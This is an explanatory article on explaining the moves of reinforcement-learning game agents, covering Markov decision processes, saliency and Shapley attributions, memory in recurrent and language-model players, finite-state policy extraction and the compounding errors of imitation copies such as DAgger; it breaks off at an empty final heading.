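# Explaining the moves of game-playing agents when each move changes what comes next

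## What does it mean to explain a move in a game?

A game-playing agent is a computer program that observes a situation in a game, acts, and then observes the new situation its action helped produce. Researchers usually build such agents by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which the program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more of them. What the agent learns is usually stored as numbers in a neural network, and nobody can easily tell from those numbers why it moved left instead of right. Explainable reinforcement learning is the branch of research that tries to explain such choices.

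*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews over 250 papers and sorts them by what they try to explain: the agent's whole way of playing, a particular stretch of play, or one action in one situation. Some of the methods it covers come from work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs into categories. It isn't obvious that these methods suit game-playing agents, because a player's move determines much of what the player sees next, while a classifier's answer has no effect on the next photograph it receives.

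### The loop of play

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the usual formal description. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives some representation of the state $S_t$ and picks an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state $S_{t+1}$. One play of the game leaves behind a trajectory:

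$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, \ldots$$

A game's state is everything about it at one moment that affects what can happen next, including anything from earlier moves that still makes a difference. The input an agent receives, such as a screen image, is its observation, which often leaves out part of the state. A card player's observation, for example, doesn't include the opponents' hands.

A policy is the rule that turns the agent's input into probabilities over actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ stands for the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the game:

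$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight an agent gives to later rewards. At $\gamma = 1$ they count in full. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* that at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away shrinks to about $1/e$, or 37 per cent, of its size. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic".

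A return belongs to one particular play, and chance may enter through the game or through the policy. The value is the return to expect on average. It comes in two forms:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid S_t = s] \qquad\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\bigr]$$

$V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from there on. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$, whether or not the policy would have chosen it, and then follows $\pi$. This return is the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. Both $V$ and $Q$ depend on the policy, since the same position is worth more to a player who will play it well. $Q$ is probably the closest formal counterpart to the everyday phrase "a good move", and it already accounts for what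 happens after the move.

### The key-and-door game

The first screen of the key-and-door game shows a key and a coin, and the agent can take only one of them. Taking the key gives a reward of 0, and taking the coin gives 1. The second screen shows a locked door and whether the agent holds the key. Opening the door gives 10 with the key and 0 without it, while walking round the door gives 2 in either case. The game then ends, and rewards are not discounted ($\gamma = 1$).

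The agent fetches the key and opens the door. If it ever arrived without the key, it would walk round. Its policy and the rules together fix every value:

| State | Action | Reward at once | What follows | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Fetch the key | 0 | Door, with key | 10 |
| Start | Take the coin | 1 | Door, without key | 3 |
| Door, with key | Open | 10 | End | 10 |
| Door, with key | Walk round | 2 | End | 2 |
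| Door, without key | Open | 0 | End | 0 |
| Door, without key | Walk round | 2 | End | 2 |

A state includes whether the agent has the key as well as where it is. "At the door with the key" and "at the door without it" are different states, because the same action earns a reward of 10 in one and 0 in the other.

Fetching the key is worth $0 + 10 = 10$ and taking the coin is worth $1 + 2 = 3$. Since the agent fetches the key with probability 1, the value of the start is $V(\text{start}) = 10$. A player who looked only at the next reward would take the coin, because fetching the key gives no immediate reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count. With discounting, the key is worth $10\gamma$ and the coin $1 + 2\gamma$, so the coin is the better first move when $\gamma < 1/8$.

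Games of this kind have been used in research on credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. Hung and colleagues described a family of tasks in which the agent must trigger some event in a first phase that gives no reward, then spends a long second phase on unrelated small rewards, and can collect a final reward only if it triggered the event. In the version in *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021), the agent has 15 steps to find a key on a five-by-five grid, later gets a reward of 10 for opening a door, and has an input that records whether it holds the key. The link between key and door is hard for learning programs as well as for people who want explanations. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) reports that a standard agent easily learned to pick up the apples that gave immediate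 rewards in the middle phase, but failed to learn to fetch the key consistently. The key-and-door game drops the apples and adds the coin and the way round, so that each of the two moves has an alternative with some merit.

### Attribution, from photographs to players

An attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to an output. For example, an image classifier is a network that takes in a photograph and outputs a score for each category, such as "dog" or "lamp". If the category score for "dog" is high, an attribution gives each pixel its own score for how much it contributed to that result. Ideally, the dog's pixels get most of the attribution. If the lawn behind the dog gets most of it, the classifier may have learned to recognise lawns instead of dogs.

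Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the simplest classifier imaginable, one that multiplies each pixel of an image $I$ by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get the score $S_c$ for category $c$:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^{\top} I + b_c$$

In this case the size of a pixel's weight tells how important the pixel is. A deep network does not have this form. Close to any given photograph $I_0$, however, a linear formula approximates it, with the derivative of the score in place of the weights:

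$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A pixel's score is the absolute value of its derivative, or the largest such value across the colour channels if the image is in colour. A saliency map shows these scores as a heat map over the photograph. Computing the whole map takes only one backward pass through the network.

Simonyan and colleagues then used the maps to locate objects, although their network had learned only from category labels, without any position labels. A segmentation step grew the brightest regions into a whole object. With five guesses at the category allowed, the method located the object wrongly in 46.4 per cent of cases, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner of that year's contest, which had learned from position labels. So the bright pixels tend to lie on the object, but only roughly.

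The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a bright pixel as one the network is "looking at". The phrase shouldn't be taken literally, because the derivative measures only how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Raw maps also tend to be noisy. A common remedy, Grad-CAM, takes derivatives at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels, averages them into one weight per channel, adds up the weighted channels and keeps only the positive contributions. The resulting map is coarser but usually more closely related to the category.

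Shapley values instead measure what changes when part of the input is missing altogether. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among players. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate them with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a motion needs a simple majority. The characteristic function $v$ (lowercase, and unrelated to the value $V$) gives the payoff that each group of players achieves by itself, which here is 1 if the group can pass a motion and 0 otherwise. No party can pass a motion alone, but any two can, because even A and C together have 51 seats.

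Now let the parties join one at a time and note how much each adds on joining. A party's Shapley value is the average of what it adds, over all possible orders. For player $i$ in a set of players $F$,

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{K \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|K|!\,(|F|-|K|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(K \cup \{i\}) - v(K)\bigr)$$

where $K$ runs over every group that could form without $i$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $K$ have joined before $i$. For party A there are four such groups. Joining nobody adds 0, joining B adds 1, joining C adds 1, and joining B and C together adds 0, because those two already had their majority. The groups containing only B or only C each have weight 1/6, so A's Shapley value is $1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3$. The same sum gives 1/3 for B and 1/3 for C. Two seats carry as much voting power as 49, which a count of seats would hide.

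Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole payoff, minus whatever the empty group gets. Players who add the same amount to every group get the same share, and a player who never adds anything gets nothing. If one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of their shares in the other two.

To explain a prediction, researchers treat the input features as the players and the output as the payoff. For a program that predicts a film's rating, the players might be the genre, the length and the cast. A parliament can vote with a party absent, but a network cannot ordinarily run with half its input missing, so researchers have to choose a rule for what the output would be if only some features were known. Different rules can give different Shapley values for the same prediction.

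Both methods work on agents almost unchanged. The screen replaces the photograph, and the probability of an action replaces the score for "dog". It is less clear what the resulting scores explain.

### The choice, its consequences and the estimate

There is no settled view of what an explanation of a move should contain. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) makes this point about reinforcement learning in general and proposes that an explanation should give the chain of events that the agent "intended" by its action. One example, from blackjack, compares the outcomes that a well-trained agent and a badly trained agent expect after asking for another card.

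Beechey and colleagues instead divide the question into three. A person may want to understand the agent's choice (which they call behaviour), the consequences of that choice (outcomes), or an estimate of those consequences (predictions). Their example is a self-driving car that finds its way by road signs. Each sign gives the direction and distance to the destination, and the car follows the direction and ignores the distance. At the first junction the sign points right, although the road to the left is just as long.

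The direction on the sign explains why the car turned right, but not the length of the journey, because a left turn would have led to a journey of the same length. The distance on the sign has no effect on the driving, but a passenger would use it to estimate how far there is to go. An explanation that mixed up these questions could wrongly attribute the length of the trip to the sign's direction.

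In the key-and-door game, the agent's choice is to fetch the key with probability 1. The consequence is a return of 10, compared with 3 for the coin. The estimate is the return that the agent's network or an onlooker predicts from the position beforehand, and it can be wrong. A half-trained network might estimate 4 for the key and 3 for the coin, and the agent would still choose correctly. Beechey and colleagues define a separate formal attribution for each of the three.

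### What the first screen cannot contain

A person who knew the game would say that the agent fetched the key because it opens a door with a reward of 10, and that the best option without the key is a way round with a reward of 2. An attribution confined to the first screen can score only the parts of that screen. It might give the key a high score and the coin a low one. Those scores are useful evidence against the suspicion that the agent was reacting to some irrelevant mark in the corner, but they are not the reason it fetched the key, as a small change to the game shows.

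Suppose the same agent, with its network unchanged, plays a second game that has an identical first screen but gives no reward for opening the door, even with the key. On that screen, the network's input, output probabilities and derivatives are all the same as in the first game, so the saliency map is the same. The Shapley values are also the same, provided that the rule for missing features draws only on first screens. But in the second game the agent fetches the key, opens the door and gets 0, when going for the coin would still have led to 3. It is therefore true only in the first game that the key opens a door with a reward of 10, and an explanation that is identical in both games cannot include that reason.

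The network's weights do depend on what lies behind the door, since an agent that had learned in the second game would take the coin, but a score for each part of the first screen does not show this dependence. Someone who knows the rules and sees the key light up on a saliency map may well conclude that the agent is going for the key to reach the reward behind the door. They would conclude the same about an agent that had merely learned to go for anything shaped like a key, and there they would be wrong.

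Explaining the agent's estimate instead of its choice leaves the same gap. Suppose the network also outputs a value of 10 for the first screen. An attribution can divide this 10 among the key, the coin and the background, showing how much the sight of the key raises the estimate, but it still includes nothing about a door. In the second game, the network would still output 10, with the same division, and the estimate would be false.

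A sufficient answer must include the state that each first move leads to and what the agent would do there. On the first move, taking the coin earns 1 more than taking the key. On the second, the agent collects 10 if it has the key and 2 if it does not, a difference of 8. Taking the key therefore earns 7 more overall, entirely because of the second move.

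## How do earlier moves reach the agent's present choice?

An earlier move can affect a later choice in two ways. It can change the state of the game, as when the agent picks up a key and later reaches the door with it. It can also change what the agent remembers, if the agent has a memory that carries information from one step to the next. An explanation that scores only the current screen can account for the key, but it misses any influence that comes through memory.

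### The Markov defence

There is a respectable case for explaining a move from the present input alone, and it rests on the Markov property. A game has this property if the present state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next, so that knowing the earlier moves as well would not change them:

$$P(S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t) = P(S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} \mid S_0, A_0, \ldots, S_t, A_t)$$

A state that includes everything that affects what can happen next has the Markov property by definition. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) write in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* that such a state contains enough information for an optimal policy.

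If the agent's input shows the full state and the agent has no memory, two plays that reach the same state by different moves produce the same action probabilities. Earlier moves can affect the choice only through the present input, so an attribution over that input covers every input to the computation.

A memoryless agent computes its action from its present input alone, even if it sees only part of the state. The stronger claim that no record of the past could have improved its choice depends on the agent seeing the full state.

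The defence doesn't cover how the position arose. An attribution would credit the agent's decision to open the door to the sight of the key, and would give the same scores if the game had handed the agent a free key at the start. But a person who asks why the agent can collect 10 here may want to know that it gave up a coin one move earlier. The defence also leaves out the move's purpose, since the consequences of opening the door are not part of the input.

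### When one screen is not the whole state

A single frame of the Atari game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) states that one observation usually does not contain all the information an agent needs to act optimally. A common remedy is frame stacking, which gives the network several recent frames at once so that it can infer the ball's direction from its successive positions.

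Chess has the same difficulty, even though both players see the whole board. A player may castle only if the king and rook have not moved, and may claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time. Two identical boards can therefore be different states. For this reason, the network of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, received castling rights, repetition counts and past positions along with the present board. An attribution that scored only the pieces on the present board would leave out part of what the network used.

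Stacking frames makes the past part of the present input, so the usual attribution methods still apply. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe work from 2016 that computed derivatives over a stack of images. If the paddle in the oldest frame gets a high score, its position in that frame affected the output, but the score can't be used to tell whether the agent moved the paddle there or the game started it there.

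A fixed-length stack of recent steps is enough only in some games. Wang and colleagues sort games by how many past steps the reward can depend on. In their version of Breakout, where the ball disappears from view, a constant number of recent steps is enough. In their versions of Minesweeper and Battleship, the number grows with the length of the game, because what an agent uncovered near the start may still matter at the end.

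### Memory as a second input

A recurrent policy keeps a running summary of the play instead of a stack of frames. This summary is a list of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$, which the network updates at every step:

$$(\hat{s}_t, h_t) = f(x_t, h_{t-1}) \qquad\qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is what the agent receives at step $t$, which may include its own last action, and $\hat{s}_t$ is the network's substitute for the full state. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* describes DRQN, a 2015 program that processed single frames in this way and matched the performance of DQN, an earlier program that used stacks of frames. A hidden state may also contain plans as well as a record of the past, as it does in some recurrent networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

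The policy thus has two inputs, $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$, and ordinary attribution scores only $x_t$. In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) discuss three ways to treat the hidden state when computing Shapley values. A variant of the key-and-door game shows how much the choice among them matters. Suppose a brief middle screen shows what the agent has just picked up, and the door screen no longer shows the key, so the agent has to carry that information in its hidden state. Suppose also that the agent has the key in half of the plays used to fill in missing features, so its average probability of opening the door is 0.5. In the play to be explained, it has the key and opens the door with probability 1, so the difference to explain is 0.5.

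| Treatment of the hidden state | Result at the door |
|---|---|
| Keep it fixed and vary only the present screen | Every part of the screen scores 0 |
| Treat it as one extra feature | The hidden state scores 0.5 |
| Vary the inputs of the whole play | The middle screen scores 0.5 |

Keeping the hidden state fixed leaves the move unexplained, because the screen at the door looks the same with and without the key. Treating the hidden state as one feature shows that the move depended on memory, but not what the agent had remembered. Only varying the whole sequence of play traces the move back to the moment when the key appeared.

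Bento and colleagues vary the whole sequence, which takes a lot of computation because $l$ past events have $2^l$ subsets. They therefore group the older events into one if their joint contribution is below a chosen threshold. In a recurrent model that detects takeovers of bank accounts, the latest event contributed on average only 41 per cent of the score in the cases the model flagged. This shows how much an explanation of the latest input alone can miss, although a result from fraud detection doesn't indicate how much game-playing agents rely on memory.

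Saliency maps can be carried back through time with the chain rule. Wang and colleagues differentiate the agent's present $Q$ estimates with respect to an earlier observation $o_t$:

$$\frac{\partial Q_n}{\partial o_t} = \sum_i \frac{\partial Q_n}{\partial \hat{s}_{n,i}} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat{s}_{n,i}}{\partial o_t}$$

Here $Q_n$ is the estimate for one action at the present step $n$, and $i$ runs over the numbers that make up $\hat{s}_n$. The result is one map for each past screen, showing how much a small change to each pixel would alter the present estimates. The calculation holds all the later screens fixed, but in real play a different early screen might have led the agent to move differently and so to see different screens afterwards. Attribution through time, like the method of Bento and colleagues, therefore measures how the past affects the present estimates through the agent's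 memory, but not through the later course of the game.

### How much do agents use their memory?

Wang and colleagues built ten games, each with one version that shows the full state and another that hides part of it. They trained agents with seven kinds of memory and included a connection that let the policy bypass the memory. In the fully visible versions, the value of a position depends only on that position, so an ideal agent would ignore everything earlier.

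In every fully visible game, screens from the first two-thirds of a play significantly influenced the trained agents' value estimates at the end. Wang and colleagues call this "value smearing". It weakens the Markov defence in practice, because an agent with memory may still use earlier screens even when the present one shows the full state.

The smearing can affect play, which derivatives alone can't show because they measure sensitivity only to tiny changes. Wang and colleagues added noise to a single past frame and found that it could alter the agent's relative $Q$ estimates and its preferred action well after the frame had gone. Shuffling the first few observations of a play had similar effects. The shuffling test is more convincing because each shuffled image was an ordinary one that the image-processing layers should have been able to process. Their agents learned from pixels without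 a model of the game, and it is unclear whether other kinds of agents behave the same way.

Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, try to express an agent's use of memory as one number, an average distance back in time. Each past step $t$ in a window of $T$ steps gets a weight $w_t$, the average size of the derivatives of later outputs $y_s$ with respect to the input $x_t$:

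$$w_t = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{s=t+1}^{T}\left\lVert\frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x_t}\right\rVert \qquad\qquad \hat{\rho}_T = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(T-t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

One of their tests asks the agent to repeat the observation from exactly one step ago, so the correct value is 1 step. The measured averages ran from 8.4 to 12.3 steps across four kinds of network, two of which did the task almost perfectly. Some of this excess may come from the formula, which counts every distance from the end of the window even though the weights include outputs from all the steps before the end. For a policy that always copies the previous observation, each $w_t$ is proportional to $1/(T-t)$, and over a window of 32 steps the formula gives $31/4.03 \approx 7.7$. A reading of 8 is therefore poor evidence that an agent uses information from eight steps back.

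In their other, more direct test, they discard all but the last $m$ observations, rebuild the hidden state from those, and measure how well the agent still does. On the one-step copying task, a GRU, a common type of network, did best with the last two observations, which is exactly what the task requires. Cutting the history has its own drawback. A network trained on long histories may do badly with a short one simply because it is unfamiliar. Some of their networks did worse for this reason on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and the present observation is nearly sufficient.

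### Small machines from recurrent players

The methods so far show when a remembered input mattered, but not what the agent did with it. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, tried to replace the whole memory with a Moore machine small enough to draw. A Moore machine has a finite set of memory states, each with an action attached, and rules for how each observation leads from one state to the next.

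They recorded the hidden states and image features of a trained recurrent policy during play. They then trained two small networks to compress these records into units that take only the values −1, 0 and 1, and to reconstruct the originals. Inserting these networks into the policy turned every hidden state and observation into one of a finite number of codes. Where this hurt performance, they trained the new network further to match the original's action probabilities. Finally, they listed the codes and transitions that occurred in play and used a standard algorithm to merge logically equivalent states.

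To check the method, Koul and colleagues applied it to artificial tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. One task required only the present observation, another only a count of steps, and another both. They recovered the correct machine in 11 of 12 configurations. They then applied the method to six Atari games, with these results across four settings of the compression:

| Game | Memory states | Distinct observations | Machine's score | Original score |
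|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3–4 | 10–12 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 24–33 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 13–14 | 79–119 | 97–100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 8–11 | 27–30 | 377–423 | 773 |
| Space Invaders | 6–12 | 27–35 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,820 |

If a machine has only one distinct observation, every screen image has the same effect on it. The Freeway policy went up at every step. The Bowling policy ran through a fixed opening sequence and then repeated a loop, which Koul and colleagues say is not obvious from watching it play. In Pong, by contrast, they found that each observation led to the same action whatever the memory state, so the policy seemed to need no memory. The machines for Breakout and Space Invaders are less informative about the original agents because they scored much lower than those agents. The Breakout machine, for example, failed to press the button that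 continues the game after the first board.

Koul and Fern revised this picture in a follow-up with two other researchers, *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020). They found that merging equivalent states had put very different game situations into the same state, which made the small machines hard to interpret. They went back to the large machines and collapsed only the fixed sequences. This left the decision points, the states from which the next step depends on the observation.

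The Pong case study narrowed to a single decision point at the start of a round, where the machine entered one of several loops. The images that led to different loops looked almost identical. The ball started in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the machine chose its loop based on that difference, which had no apparent strategic value.

Danesh and colleagues then removed branches one at a time, sent the machine down the most frequent branch instead, and kept each change that didn't lower the score. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point this way. One Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820.

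Koul and colleagues described a Pong policy that needed no memory, and Danesh and colleagues described one that needed no observations. The two findings are compatible because the games were deterministic. The same actions always produced the same screens, so the step count and the screen gave a policy the same information, and it could use either. Most of the original agents did branch on the screen, but the branches made no difference to the score. Therefore, even if an attribution accurately highlighted the ball in Pong, a person could be wrong to infer that the agent needed to see it.

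Randomness makes this kind of analysis harder. In a lunar-landing task with random variation, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points in one machine and 19 of 249 in another, which suggests that the observations mattered in that task. When Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with randomness, different plays produced largely separate sets of states, and the machines were no longer easy to analyse. Saulières classes both studies among the methods that explain a policy by building an interpretable substitute. How useful a substitute is depends on how closely it matches the original policy and whether people can still understand it.

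### Players whose memory is text

A language model can also play games, usually in text. At each turn it receives its context, a text that may include the task, earlier observations, its own earlier moves and the reasoning it wrote down. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) counts the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as a form of memory that uses a fixed window of previous inputs. In that respect, a context resembles a very long stack of frames.

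Earlier moves can affect a choice through the game state or through the record of earlier steps in the agent's context. An experimenter can separate these two routes because a context, unlike a hidden state, can be read and edited. If the experimenter changes only the record of an earlier step and keeps the game state fixed, any change in the next move must come from the record.

*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) describes a similar comparison in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The agent had to look at an alarm clock under a desk lamp. It started in the middle of the room and went to a desk, where it found both objects. When the experimenters replayed this first decision without a hint, the model gave "go to" a probability of 0.835. They then added one of two hints from the agent's store of past experience, keeping the observation and available actions the same. One hint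 presented going somewhere as the action to take, and the other presented it as already done. The first made "go to" more likely, while the second suppressed it in favour of "look", although the agent had not yet gone anywhere.

A false record of an earlier move can therefore change the agent's next move even when the game itself hasn't changed. But this is a single illustrative case, and the hints came from a store of past experience, not from the agent's own moves in the current play, so it doesn't show how strongly language-model players usually depend on their own earlier steps.

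Written reasoning raises a further problem because it becomes part of the context for later moves. Suppose a player writes that it is fetching the key to open a door. That sentence may make the player more likely to open the door later, even if it fetched the key only because it tends to pick up keys. An experimenter could test whether the sentence affects later moves by deleting it and replaying the decision at the door. To test whether the sentence gives the true cause of the first move, the experimenter would have to remove the door from the game's description and see whether the player still fetches the key. The ALFWorld comparison changed retrieved hints, so it doesn't show whether a player's stated reasons match the causes of its moves.

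## Why do most explanation methods treat each move as a separate prediction, and what goes wrong?

Of the works Saulières reviewed, 176 explain whole policies, 90 explain single actions and only 13 explain sequences of moves. Six of those 13 compare the agent's sequence with an alternative. The search stopped at 2024, and some works fall into more than one category.

Of the 90 works on single actions, 54 explain the action by features of the state in which the agent took it, and so treat the move as a prediction from one input. They include 32 that draw saliency maps, 15 that use the general-purpose tools LIME and SHAP, and 5 that construct a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently. Most of the other 36 describe an expected outcome, such as a later state or a reward.

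The works on whole policies are harder to classify. In 88 of them, the policy takes a readable form, such as a list of rules, but a rule that links a state to an action doesn't show what the action leads to. Another 29 summarise the agent's play, mostly with sequences of states and actions, so a person can see at least some of the consequences.

### How the habit arose

Saulières suspects that sequences are neglected because of the field's roots in research on classifiers, where most methods explain either one decision or the whole model. Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also observes that research on explanation has concentrated on classification. Methods from that research were easy to borrow. Grad-CAM, for example, works on any standard convolutional image network without changing or retraining it, and several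 researchers applied it directly to agents.

Standard software made borrowing even easier, because it accepts any function that turns an input into an output. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, also works from an input and a model, and neither method requires a next state or a reward.

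Including future moves in an explanation takes more computation. With four possible moves at each step, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, ways to play the next ten steps, even without counting chance events. *Personalized Path Recourse* (Hong and Wang, 2024) discusses a 2021 method that searches for a better sequence differing from the original in at most $k$ actions. The method goes through all possible states and actions, so it can handle only small games. Hong and Wang also found that most counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning still explain one action at a time.

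The computation required is a weaker justification for treating each move as a separate prediction when only one move changes. If the agent's own policy makes all the later moves, a deterministic game needs just one roll-out (a simulated continuation from a chosen state) for each alternative move. A game with chance needs more roll-outs, to average over random outcomes. Either way, the researcher needs a simulator that can start from the chosen state, which LIME and SHAP do not require.

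### Five assumptions that fail in games

Methods built for classifiers rely, to varying degrees, on five assumptions.

*The model does not influence which inputs it receives.* An agent breaks this assumption, because its moves determine its state distribution, which is how often its own play brings it to each state. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write this distribution as

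$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $d_\pi^t$ is the distribution of states at step $t$ for a player who follows policy $\pi$. The agent in the key-and-door game spends half its steps at the start and half at the door with the key. It never reaches the door without the key. Tests on its recorded play therefore can't show whether an explanation holds there, although an agent that took the coin in one play out of ten would reach that state in one play out of ten.

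Perturbation methods alter some features and leave the others unchanged, as if features could vary independently. If the door screen also showed the coin, an altered screen could show the agent holding both the key and the coin, which the rules make impossible.

Most explanation methods assume that the output has no later consequences. A classifier's mistake produces one wrong label, but in a game, the harm from a mistake depends on what comes after it. In the key-and-door game, the loss from the wrong action is 7 at the start, 8 at the door with the key, and 2 at the door without it. An attribution for the action probabilities doesn't reflect these differences.

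The contributions of separate steps don't always add up, although treating each move as a separate prediction assumes they do. Suppose a player earns 3 by taking the coin and walking round the door. Changing only the first step, to fetching the key, lowers the return to 2. Changing only the second, to trying the door, lowers it to 1. Adding these two effects predicts a return of 0 for making both changes, but the actual return is 10.

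A game supplies rewards but no list of correct moves to check against, unlike the labelled photographs used for classifiers. In the key-and-door game, the better first move depends on what the player will do later. Fetching the key is worth 10 to a player who will open the door, but only 2 to one who will walk round it anyway. The second player should take the coin instead, for a total of 3. Huber points out that rewards define an agent's goals only indirectly, so an optimal strategy can still differ from what people expect. An explanation that looks odd may therefore be wrong, or it may accurately describe an odd way of playing.

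These assumptions can cause a lot of trouble, for example when a method explains a policy by copying it into a simpler model or explains a decision by tracing it back to training data.

### A copy that strays from the original's path

Saulières found 34 works that explain a policy through a simpler copy, as Koul and colleagues did with their small machines. Half of the 34 use decision trees. A natural way to test a copy is to record states from the original agent's play and measure how often the copy chooses the same action as the agent.

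Suppose the two agree on 99 per cent of moves. For a classifier, that would mean about two disagreements in 200 photographs, each with no effect on the rest. In a game of 200 moves, the chance that the copy never deviates is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

if the errors are independent and equally likely at every move. Real errors may cluster. If they all occur in one rare kind of position, many games will pass without any. But when the copy does deviate, it may reach states that the original never visited. The 99 per cent was measured on the original's states, so it no longer applies.

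Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved in 2010 how bad this can get. Let $\pi^*$ be the original, $\hat\pi$ the copy, and $\epsilon$ the copy's error rate on states from the original's play. Each of the $T$ moves has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost of a game. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square arises because a longer game gives the copy more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more moves to lose afterwards. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the calculation for a copy that never recovers. The first error comes at move $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and the copy then loses all $T-t+1$ moves from there to the end. When $\epsilon T$ is small, the expected loss is about $\epsilon T^2/2$.

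With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, such a copy loses about 19 moves on average in a game of 200 and about 71 in a game of 400, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. With an error rate of 1 per cent, it loses about 114 moves out of 200. The bound is useless in that case because it gives 400, more than the number of moves in the game. The bound also describes the worst case, and the copy would lose far fewer moves in a game where it could recover from its mistakes.

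Ross and colleagues observed the problem in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, they trained a linear model to imitate a human driver from the screen image. Training it on more laps of human driving did not make it fall off the track less often, because the laps were much alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., they trained another model to imitate a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The model often got stuck against obstacles because it had no examples of how to get away.

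### Training the copy on its own mistakes

Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It starts like the ordinary method, by collecting the original's plays and fitting a copy to them. The copy then plays the game, and the original supplies the action it would have taken in each state the copy reaches. DAgger adds these examples to the earlier ones, fits a new copy to the whole collection, and repeats. At the end, it keeps the copy that does best in validation.

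In the key-and-door game, a copy trained only on the agent's plays sees the door only when it has the key, so it may learn to open the door even without the key. If it then takes the coin by mistake, it will try the locked door and finish with a return of 1. DAgger would record that visit along with the move the agent would make there, which is to walk round. The next copy could then finish with 3 after the same mistake, reducing the loss from the mistake from 9 to 7.

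In Super Tux Kart, DAgger used one lap of training per round, and after 15 rounds its copy never fell off the track. An earlier method that mixes several policies still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., where stages average about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, DAgger's copies travelled about 3,000 units on average. They learned to get past obstacles but often failed to finish the stage.

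These experiments were about playing well, but the method also suits explanation, because a trained network can produce an action for any state the copy reaches. A human teacher gets tired of answering questions about strange positions.

DAgger's theoretical advantage depends on whether the original can recover from a mistake. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the original makes every move after it. If the copy has error rate $\epsilon$ on the states it reaches itself, then

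$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

When the original can recover from a mistake within a few moves, $u$ stays small and the bound grows only in proportion to the length of the game. When one mistake ruins the rest of the game, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with the square of the game's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case, even if it can query the original during play. DAgger teaches a copy how the original would recover, so it can't help when recovery is impossible.

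### Decision trees and what is at stake

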